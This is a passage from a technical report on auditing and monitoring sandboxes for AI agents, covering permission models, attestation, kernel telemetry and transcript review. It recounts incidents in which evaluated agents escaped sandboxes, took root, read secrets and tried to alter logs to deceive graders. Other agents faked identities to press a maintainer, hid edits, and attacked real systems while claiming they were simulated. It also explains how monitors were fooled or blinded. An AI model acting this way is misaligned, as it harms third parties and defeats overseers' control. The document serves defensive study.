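Others doubt that a stronger sandbox is enough. In Gold's *What went wrong* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says that the sandbox was not fully cut off and that neither OpenAI nor the vendor knew of the flaw. She wants companies to isolate models more aggressively and search their systems thoroughly for weaknesses. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), calling it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

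JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, and notes that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But the agents then got out through another flaw that nobody had reported. JFrog also lists a further critical flaw in Artifactory that could give an attacker administrator access. It affects versions starting at 7.161.0, the release JFrog had directed customers to for the earlier fixes. Fast repairs are clearly worthwhile, but JFrog, as the vendor, has an interest in presenting them as the answer.

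The dispute is partly about the word "configuration". The critics object to OpenAI's plan for the containers, and nothing in the company's report suggests that the containers' settings differed from that plan. The plan included access to Artifactory, so an auditor who checked the containers against the plan would have passed them.

I think a better plan would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that became root on 9 July could not get past the network controls directly, so it needed Artifactory to reach the internet. If Artifactory had had no outside connection and had offered only packages that staff had copied in, the agent would have had to find another way out. The shared credential was also a mistake, and someone could have found it without knowing of any flaw. Checking the credential's permissions would have shown that agents that only needed to download packages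 could also write files.

It is less clear that such changes would have protected OpenAI's own systems. Even without an internet connection, Artifactory would have been a complex program on the internal network, and the agents had taken control of it in June. On 19 July, they gained root access on one of its host machines and administrator rights over the surrounding cluster. They used credentials they found to create load balancers that may have exposed internal systems to the internet. At that point the agents could change the network boundary meant to confine them.

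Cotra's argument is more about the next incident than this one, and OpenAI's data support part of it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for another way to pass. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that models attacked the infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Operators can therefore make attacks on a sandbox less likely by removing impossible tasks and changing how they run the model, but neither change fixes a vulnerability in the sandbox.

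### Auditing the services that an agent may use

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that if an agent can take over a service it is allowed to contact, it can also reach whatever that service can reach. People who compile lists of permitted destinations should therefore ask what an agent could do from each one, in addition to the usual question of what data could leave through it. GitLab recommends blocking functions that the service's ordinary users don't need, limiting its outgoing connections, watching it for unusual requests, and securing it as if it were open to the internet.

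For `agent-42`, the operator can work out the consequences before anyone finds a flaw:

| Service | What the agent should be able to do | What it could do if it controlled the service | After tighter restrictions |
| - | - | - | - |
| Package mirror | Download packages | Contact any internet address and alter packages that other jobs install | No outside connection, and packages on read-only storage |
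| `model-proxy` | Send requests to the model | Use the API key and contact any internet address | Use the API key and contact only the model's provider |

The third column follows from the settings of the two services, so the operator has to audit their networks, mounts, credentials and software versions as well as the agent container's. If the mirror runs on the same host and has the control socket mounted, an agent that took over the mirror would probably have root on the host, even though `agent-42` passes every check.

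The operator should also find out what each service stores and who can read it. An agent can leave a message anywhere it can write and another agent can read, including file names and error logs. A separate mirror for each job, with no writable storage, would prevent most of this. If that is too expensive, the operator can at least make the mirror read-only for agents and test the restriction by trying to write to the mirror with the agents' credential.

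These measures take time and are inconvenient. When the test suite needs a new package, a person has to review it and copy it to the mirror, and the package may still be malicious. The model proxy has to let the agent communicate with the model's provider, because the agent can't work otherwise. As the Cowork case showed, a single approved address may offer functions that the operator never meant to allow.

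### Whether a program can calculate everything an agent could reach

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no program can determine for every possible system, given all its permissions, whether the agent could ever gain a particular one.

They describe permissions as a table. The rows are subjects, such as users or programs, the columns are objects, and each cell contains the rights that a subject has over an object. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or remove a right and create or destroy a subject or object. Written in this style, a command for indirect reach could be:

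```
command borrow(x, y, z)
  if control in (x, y) and
     connect in (y, z)
  then enter connect into (x, z)
end
```

If `agent-42` controls the mirror and the mirror can connect to the internet, this command lets `agent-42` connect to it too. A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that did not contain it before. To decide whether a system is safe, we have to determine whether such a sequence exists.

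The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each position on the machine's memory tape becomes a subject, and the rights in the table represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. The commands carry out the machine's steps, adding a new subject whenever it needs more tape. The chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

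Despite this result, some systems can be analyzed. If each command may carry out only one operation, a program can always find the answer. The same is true if no command creates subjects or objects, although Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the calculation can then become impractically long. The take-grant model, which other researchers developed around the same time, has a small fixed set of rules for passing on rights. A program can find leaks in it quickly, even though the rules allow new subjects to be created.

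An audit of one fixed container is usually a solvable case. The agent constantly creates processes and files, but the operator can treat all the container's processes as one subject. This is reasonable for the repaired `agent-42` because its processes run as the same user, have no capabilities and cannot gain any by starting a program. The simplification fails if the agent can create subjects outside the container, for example through the control socket or with permission to create pods. Withholding that access makes the container safer and its reach easier to calculate.

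Suppose the model then has 6 subjects, 10 objects and 4 kinds of right. The table has 240 possible entries, each present or absent, so there are 2²⁴⁰ possible tables, far too many to check. The operator can avoid checking them all by keeping every command but removing from it any operation that removes a right or destroys a subject or object. Because commands only check that rights are present, this change may produce false alarms but cannot hide a leak. A program can then apply every command repeatedly until no new entries appear. It will add at most 240 entries, which takes a fraction of a second.

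The program can find only the routes that the model's rules allow. A model of OpenAI's environment based on the intended permissions would have contained a rule that agents may download packages from Artifactory, and the program would have found no route to the internet. The flaws in Artifactory amounted to extra rules that nobody had written down. An operator can allow for such flaws by adding a pessimistic rule that any agent permitted to contact a service might also gain control of it. With that rule, the program would have found the route through Artifactory. It would also find many routes that no agent could use in practice, so the operator has to decide which ones to close.

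### When the host itself is compromised

The engine record and the kernel state are good evidence only while the operator controls the host. An intruder with root on the host can replace the `docker` program with one that prints the expected settings, or alter the kernel so that `/proc` omits a process. The audit would then look clean no matter how the container was configured.

Events at OpenAI make this a practical concern. On 19 July, the agents that broke into the company's infrastructure read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. During the evaluations, agents had also tried to alter the logs of their own actions to deceive the scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used, and it doesn't report any agent falsifying a host's settings.

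The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to sort through the messages. Cotra told Axios that they don't believe that agent deceived them, but that there is no way to confirm this.

Measured boot makes it harder to hide changes to the software that a machine starts. Each program in the start-up sequence calculates a hash of the next one before running it, and sends the hash to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines the hash with the value already in one of its registers:

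new value = SHA-256(old value, followed by the hash)

Software can add to a register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If an intruder replaces the kernel, the final value will differ, and malicious software that starts later cannot restore the expected value. Measured boot only records what the machine starts. A separate feature, secure boot, blocks programs that lack an approved signature from starting.

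In remote attestation, another computer checks these values. It sends the machine a random number, and the TPM signs the number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old reply. The other computer verifies the signature and compares the values with those of approved software.

If the check succeeds, a genuine chip has recorded that the machine started with the approved firmware and kernel, provided that the first program in the sequence was honest. The result leaves several things unproven:

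- The approved software may have flaws. A correctly measured kernel can contain a bug like the one OpenAI's agents used.
- An intruder may have broken in after the machine started. The register values describe the start-up and usually stay the same when someone exploits a running kernel.
- The container may have the wrong settings. Ordinary measured boot does not cover Docker's configuration or the options with which someone created `agent-42`.
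- The audit output may come from elsewhere. A compromised machine could pass the random number on to an honest one and return its reply, unless the operator ties the attestation to the connection that carries the audit data.

Linux can extend the measurements to programs and files that the machine uses after start-up. The other computer could then detect a replaced `docker` program, but not a change that an intruder makes only in memory. In a cloud virtual machine, the TPM is often software that the provider runs, so the operator also has to trust the provider.

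The operator can limit the damage by rebuilding hosts regularly from a known image and attesting each one before any agent starts. After the incident, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and rebuilt the whole cluster. For `agent-42`, the operator should send each audit's results to another machine as soon as the audit finishes, so that an intruder who later gains root can falsify new results but not rewrite old ones. The operator can also compare the results with records made outside the host. If the cloud provider's network logs show the host contacting an unknown address while `/proc` shows no process that could have done so, the operator should stop trusting the host and examine a copy of its disk on another machine.

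## Runtime monitoring and how the two work together

The repaired `agent-42` passes every check, but its operator still doesn't know what the agent does between audits. Finding out requires runtime monitoring, which continuously records and checks what the agent and its processes do. Records can come from the kernel, which handles every system call; the network path out of the container; and the transcript of the model's messages, commands and stated reasoning.

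### Process starts and system calls

Falco, Tetragon and Tracee are open-source tools that record events in the host's kernel and raise alerts. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. The kernel checks each program for safety, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as when a process starts or opens a file. These tools work outside the container and need no cooperation from the agent, so they also record what a script does after the agent has started it.

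The overhead of monitoring depends mostly on which events the operator records. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured it for Docker containers on a 24-core machine. Recording every new process added 1.2 to 1.3 percent to the CPU time of the test workload, recording every incoming connection added 0.8 to 1.7 percent, and recording file creation added 8 to 9 percent. These figures are for sensors that run when a system call begins. To record whether the kernel allowed the call, a sensor usually has to run again when the call ends, which roughly doubles its work. Isovalent, the company behind Tetragon, claims an overhead below 2 percent for recording every process start, which is consistent with the independent measurements.

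On Linux 6.0 and later, the operator can attach some sensors to one container's control group, so that they never run for other processes. In the process test, this lowered the overhead to 0.45 percent, compared with 1.66 percent for recording everything and sorting it afterwards. However, Docker creates a new control group each time the container starts, so the operator has to reattach the sensors after every restart.

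A busy container can produce events faster than the monitoring program can process them. The buffer between the kernel and the program then fills, and later events are lost. Houssel and colleagues tested four tools that build graphs of how processes and files affect each other, and these lost 90 to 100 percent of events in most workloads. A fifth tool, eAudit, which writes a plain stream of system calls, lost none. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), a script that generated events as fast as possible caused the tracing tool LTTng to lose 71.9 percent of them on a 32-core virtual machine. An attacker could use such a flood to hide other actions, and a coding agent might cause one by accident when compiling a large project.

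The operator can at least find out that events are missing. According to Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events*, Falco can respond to a loss by ignoring it, writing to its log, raising an alert or shutting down. If Falco shuts down, the operator loses the remaining events too, so this is a poor choice for an unattended agent unless something else then stops the agent. Falco can also publish a running count of lost events, which belongs in the audit record.

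Even a complete log can contain false entries. A program can change a file name in its memory after the sensor has read it but before the kernel uses it, and the log will then show a harmless name for an operation on another file. Of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, 282 take at least one argument that a program could change this way. The proportion is slightly higher, over 70 percent, among the calls that Falco's and Tracee's attack rules refer to. Sensors attached to the kernel's later security checks resist the trick because the kernel has made its own copy of the argument by then. Tracee and Tetragon both support such sensors.

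Under gVisor or Kata Containers, a sensor in the host's kernel misses most of the agent's system calls, because another kernel handles them. The operator then needs a sensor inside the sandbox or one supplied by the sandbox's developers.

### Linking actions to the model's instructions

A log of system calls records what an agent did, but not why. If `agent-42` writes a script and runs it, the events look much the same whether the user asked for the script or a malicious README file did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines kernel events with the agent's conversation. The tool attaches to the encryption library on the agent's machine and copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. It then links a reply to an action if the agent or one of its descendant processes acted within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, or if the same file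 name, address or command appears in both. A second language model reviews the combined record.

In one test, a hidden prompt on a web page told a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, as if this were part of building the software. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

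The example container would need a different arrangement because its agent sends unencrypted requests to `model-proxy`, which encrypts them for the model's provider. No encryption library in the container handles the conversation, but the operator can record it at the proxy.

AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants, which leaves a gap when the agent acts through a file. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script and adds an entry to the system's schedule. The scheduler runs the script an hour later, but it is not a descendant of the agent, which may have finished long before. The researchers' tool labels each exchange with the model and passes the label to every process, file and connection that the exchange affects. The scheduler picked up the label when it opened the script, so the researchers could trace the resulting connection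 back to the original request. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss this case, and list a direct comparison as future work.

The approved `/workspace` mount in the example creates the same gap. The lowest-overhead sensors, which monitor only the container's control group, would record the agent writing a build script but not what the script does when a job on the host later runs it.

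*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way but does not record the conversation. Its sensor marks the agent's processes, every ordinary file they write to, and every process that later reads one of those files. In all 120 test runs, the sensor reconstructed the chain from the agent's script, which wrote and renamed a file, to an unrelated program on the host that read it. Langfuse, a tracing service connected only to the agent's application, recorded none of the other program's actions.

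Agent-Warden has limitations too. It does not cover memory-mapped files or io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. Its marks are held in memory, so a restart erases them, and the kernel may discard them when memory runs short. Marks can also spread too widely, because Agent-Warden treats everything a program does after reading one marked file as suspect. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many links their tool misses or reports wrongly.

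The two teams that record conversations measured the extra time for similar tasks in Claude Code:

| Tool and measurement | Understanding a repository | Writing code | Compiling |
| - | - | - | - |
| AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| AgentSight, by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

Each figure is an average of only three or five runs, and the time an agent takes varies with the model's replies, so small differences mean little. Cui and colleagues measured 0.2 to 3.5 percent for Agent-Warden over 90 rounds of a synthetic workload that used no model.

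### Network flows

A flow record contains a connection's two addresses, the ports, the time and the amount of data, but usually not the content. For `agent-42`, the operator should collect flow records on the host, before Docker replaces the container's address with the host's. The cloud provider's records are a useful second copy, but they cannot show which container made the connection.

Recording connections adds little overhead compared with recording every packet. CamFlow, one of the graph-building tools that Houssel and colleagues tested, stores each packet as a separate item. In the network test, it had 55 percent overhead and still lost about 95 percent of events.

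Flow records are best at revealing connections to unapproved destinations and much weaker when the destination is permitted. In the Cowork case, the stolen files went to Anthropic's own API, so a flow record would have shown only an upload to an approved address. To see more than that, the operator needs the proxy's log, which can include the requested function, the account and the content. A log at the package mirror can likewise show that an agent tried to write a file when it should only download packages. Neither log covers traffic that takes another route, so the operator still needs the host's records to confirm that there is none.

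### The transcript

The transcript is the only one of these records that can show what the agent was told and how the model explained its actions. A reviewer can spot an injected instruction or a misunderstood task in it before any unusual system call occurs. It normally includes the commands the model issued and the output the model received, but not everything those commands did. For example, if a test suite uploads a file without printing a message, the transcript may contain only "all tests passed".

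The operator also has to consider who can alter the transcript. In the example, the loop runs inside the container, so the agent's commands can change a transcript the loop saves in `/workspace`. The proxy's copy is outside the agent's control.

Stated reasoning is weaker evidence than a recorded command. Anthropic notes that language models do not always put into words everything that influences them.

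Reading transcripts is also expensive at scale. Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its first search found six affected runs among 141,006. If a reviewer draws a share *f* of all transcripts at random, the chance of including at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − *f*)⁶

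A 1 percent sample would have about a 6 percent chance of including one, and a 10 percent sample would have a 47 percent chance. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise the problem.

### How an audit and monitoring support each other

Monitoring software comes with general rules, which have the same weakness as general benchmarks. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) cites several, including a Tetragon policy for the system call that mounts filesystems and a Falco rule for writes to program directories. These suit almost any machine, but they cannot include the addresses that one particular agent may contact. The baseline does. For the example, the operator could turn its network row into this Falco rule, where 172.30.0.2 is the model proxy, 172.30.0.3 the package mirror and 127.0.0.11 Docker's name server:

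```
- rule: Agent connects outside its baseline
  desc: Agents may contact only the model proxy and the package mirror
  condition: >
    evt.type = connect and container.name startswith "agent-"
    and fd.type in (ipv4, ipv6)
    and not fd.sip in ("172.30.0.2", "172.30.0.3", "127.0.0.11")
  output: "Unexpected connection (program=%proc.name to=%fd.name)"
  priority: WARNING
```

The rule depends on the proxy's address, which Docker may change after a restart, so the operator should assign fixed addresses. A test suite that starts a local web server will cause false alarms unless the operator also allows 127.0.0.1. The rule will miss any traffic that a program sends without calling `connect`, as it can with a single UDP message.

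Other rows of the baseline become rules in the same way. No process in `agent-42` should run as a user other than 1000, and none should mount anything. The second rule misses mounts that an administrator makes on the host and that propagate into the container, because the process that makes them runs outside the container. A program that watches the container's `mountinfo` file detects these mounts.

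A lack of alerts can mean either that the agent has broken no rule or that the sensor does not cover its container. An audit should therefore confirm that the sensor is running on this host, that its filters include this container and that its count of lost events is not rising. The best evidence comes from a deliberate violation, in which the operator starts a second container named `agent-test` on `agent-net`, has it connect to a server that the baseline does not allow, and checks that an alert arrives. Repeating the test with a destination that refuses the connection shows whether failed attempts also trigger an alert. Such attempts are often the first sign that an agent is exploring.

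The sensor also needs auditing because it has extensive rights over the host's kernel. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for such a tool.

In return, monitoring shows when the configuration drifts from the baseline. Docker's events include brief changes made between audits, and the operator can use each event to trigger an immediate audit of the affected container.

Monitoring also shows which permissions nobody uses. Suppose the mirror offers packages for several programming languages, and none of the last 300 jobs has requested a JavaScript package. The operator could remove the JavaScript packages to leave the agent less to exploit. By the same calculation as for a sample of a fleet, up to 1 percent of jobs might still need them, so an easy way to restore them is worth keeping. For a container that has kept some capabilities, a sensor can record when the kernel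 checks for each one. ConProv, another of the tools in the study by Houssel and colleagues, does this. The operator should check for lost events before removing anything, since a capability may seem unused only because the relevant event is missing.

### An incident with the intended settings

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, acted against real people from an environment that AISI had deliberately connected to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. It tested seven models in 122 runs. Each agent ran in a virtual machine and could use the open internet to download tools. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks,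 so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files, hoping they or their AI coding tools would run its code. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used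 the accounts it had left behind. The virtual machines separated these agents from each other, but they could all use the same website.

The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. It concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being careful.

AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so agents may have been active unnoticed for up to three days. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had used only ordinary connections to GitHub,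 which the evaluation allowed, the alert might have come later or not at all.

An audit against AISI's plan would have passed the internet connection, since the plan required it. It might have found a mistake in the task prompt, which in several runs led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people.

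A narrower baseline would have helped. "Internet access: yes" permits far more than downloading tools. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, and it is now adding them to its cyber ranges and will require staff to justify internet access each time. But a list of approved sites might not have been enough. GitHub is a common source of security tools, so it could easily have been on the list. A rule that allows the whole site also allows proposing changes to other people's code. The proxy would have had to permit downloads and block everything else.

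AISI admits it had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Such a monitor could have flagged the first fake identity, days before an unusual data transfer was flagged. OpenAI's security tools did raise alerts in June, but staff let the evaluation continue. For alerts to reduce harm, someone must decide in advance how to respond to them.

### Which monitors would have caught Anthropic's incidents

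After its own evaluations had reached the real internet by mistake, Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts to see what each would have done. The tests with published rates cover the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| - | - | - | - |
| Cyber classifiers, which block hacking by users | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
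| Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions before they run | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged | Incident flagged |

Anthropic reports that a fourth kind, its new live monitors for sandbox escapes, reliably catches this behaviour. It gives no rates for them and built them after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

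The cyber classifiers could not have run in these evaluations, although they look best in the table. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (units of text, usually parts of words), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped the run just as quickly if the model had behaved as intended.

Auto mode was designed for ordinary coding, where it denies a single action and lets the agent continue. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Auto mode asks the user to decide after three denials in a row. If each action had an independent 66 percent chance of denial, three given actions in a row would all be denied 29 percent of the time. At the internal model's denial rate of 7 percent, this would happen 0.03 percent of the time,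 so the user might never hear about its attack. Anthropic thinks the denial rate was so low because that run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode was instructed to allow.

The offline monitor is a language model that reads the transcript, including the agent's reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor relied on this claim and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent.

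At least one monitor should still see the model's reasoning. In the internal model's run, the monitor flagged nothing in the commands or results alone, and it probably caught the attack only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. An operator could run the same monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This costs about twice as much and produces more false alarms.

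### Why a network fact does not depend on the agent's beliefs

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual command outputs from the incident, without the preceding conversation. The copies were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from real systems than the model had been during the attack. The long conversation, which began with the claim that there was no internet access, had apparently affected how the model interpreted the outputs. A monitor that reads the same conversation can also fail to recognize that the systems are real.

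If the container's routing table and a connection test show an open route to the internet, the route is open regardless of the prompt or the model's conclusions. The agent's reasoning cannot influence the result, as long as the operator collects it outside the container. An auditor can also check for an open route before the first run, when there is no reasoning to read.

The operator can pass this fact on to the monitor. A monitor told that the container can reach the public internet has reason to treat an upload to a public package registry as real, even if the agent calls it simulated. If the audit shows that the container is sealed, the monitor can treat any successful connection to a public address as an emergency.

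Neither an agent nor its monitor can work out from the network settings whether an action is allowed. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model acted against the company's system in about 69 percent of samples. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The operator therefore has to tell both the agent and the monitor what is in scope.

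### Anthropic's practices since August 2026

On 31 August, Anthropic published the practices it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It says it also follows them internally. Anthropic had largely relied on the configuration, and the practices add further layers of defence to it.

The first step is still to verify the configuration before every evaluation. As in the example's original baseline, the sandbox should by default connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox.

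Before a series of runs, the tester also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration without running anything. It then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, which would contain the model if it escaped the first.

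It makes sense to read the configuration before the supervised attempt, because reading it takes little effort and can immediately reveal an open route or a mounted socket. The attempt can then reveal flaws that no setting shows. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and at that rate 1,000 similar runs could include about 30 escapes. Anthropic recommends testing at length because evaluators may repeat an evaluation thousands of times.

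Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look outside its scope. Every prompt should state the permitted targets and actions, and should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the factual version becomes false, and the agent may then doubt that anything it finds is real, while the instruction remains valid.

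During the run, a monitor compares the model's reasoning, actions and network activity with the stated scope. If the agent exceeds that scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person. Anthropic's internal version blocks the action before it runs. This matters for an agent that can publish a package or delete a record in a single step, because a monitor that reacts a minute later can only limit the damage.

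Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. This search could not reveal configuration mistakes that no model had used.

### Combined evidence for the example

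For the repaired `agent-42`, the operator can now combine the evidence from both methods:

| Question | Audit evidence | Monitoring evidence | What neither shows |
| - | - | - | - |
| Which host files can the agent use? | `mountinfo` lists only `/workspace` as a shared host directory | File events in the container, and host programs that later open the agent's files | What the agent's code does after someone copies it to another machine |
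| Where can it send data? | Routes, firewall rules and the members of `agent-net` | Flow records on the host, and logs at the proxy and the mirror | Data disguised as ordinary requests to a permitted service |
| Does it have credentials? | Variable names, keyed hashes and a search of the mounted files | Logins in the logs of the services that issued them | Copies that someone made earlier and has not used |
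| Can it gain privileges? | Capability sets, NoNewPrivs, seccomp rules and software versions | Processes with an unexpected user or capability | Flaws that nobody has reported or used |
| Has the configuration changed? | Differences between two snapshots | Docker events and new mounts | Changes by an intruder who controls the host and its sensors |
| Is it working with other agents? | Shared networks, directories and writable services | Similar messages in several transcripts, or unusual file names on the mirror | Messages through a channel that nobody has thought to check |
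| What is it trying to do? | None | Its commands and stated reasoning | Aims that the model never puts into words |
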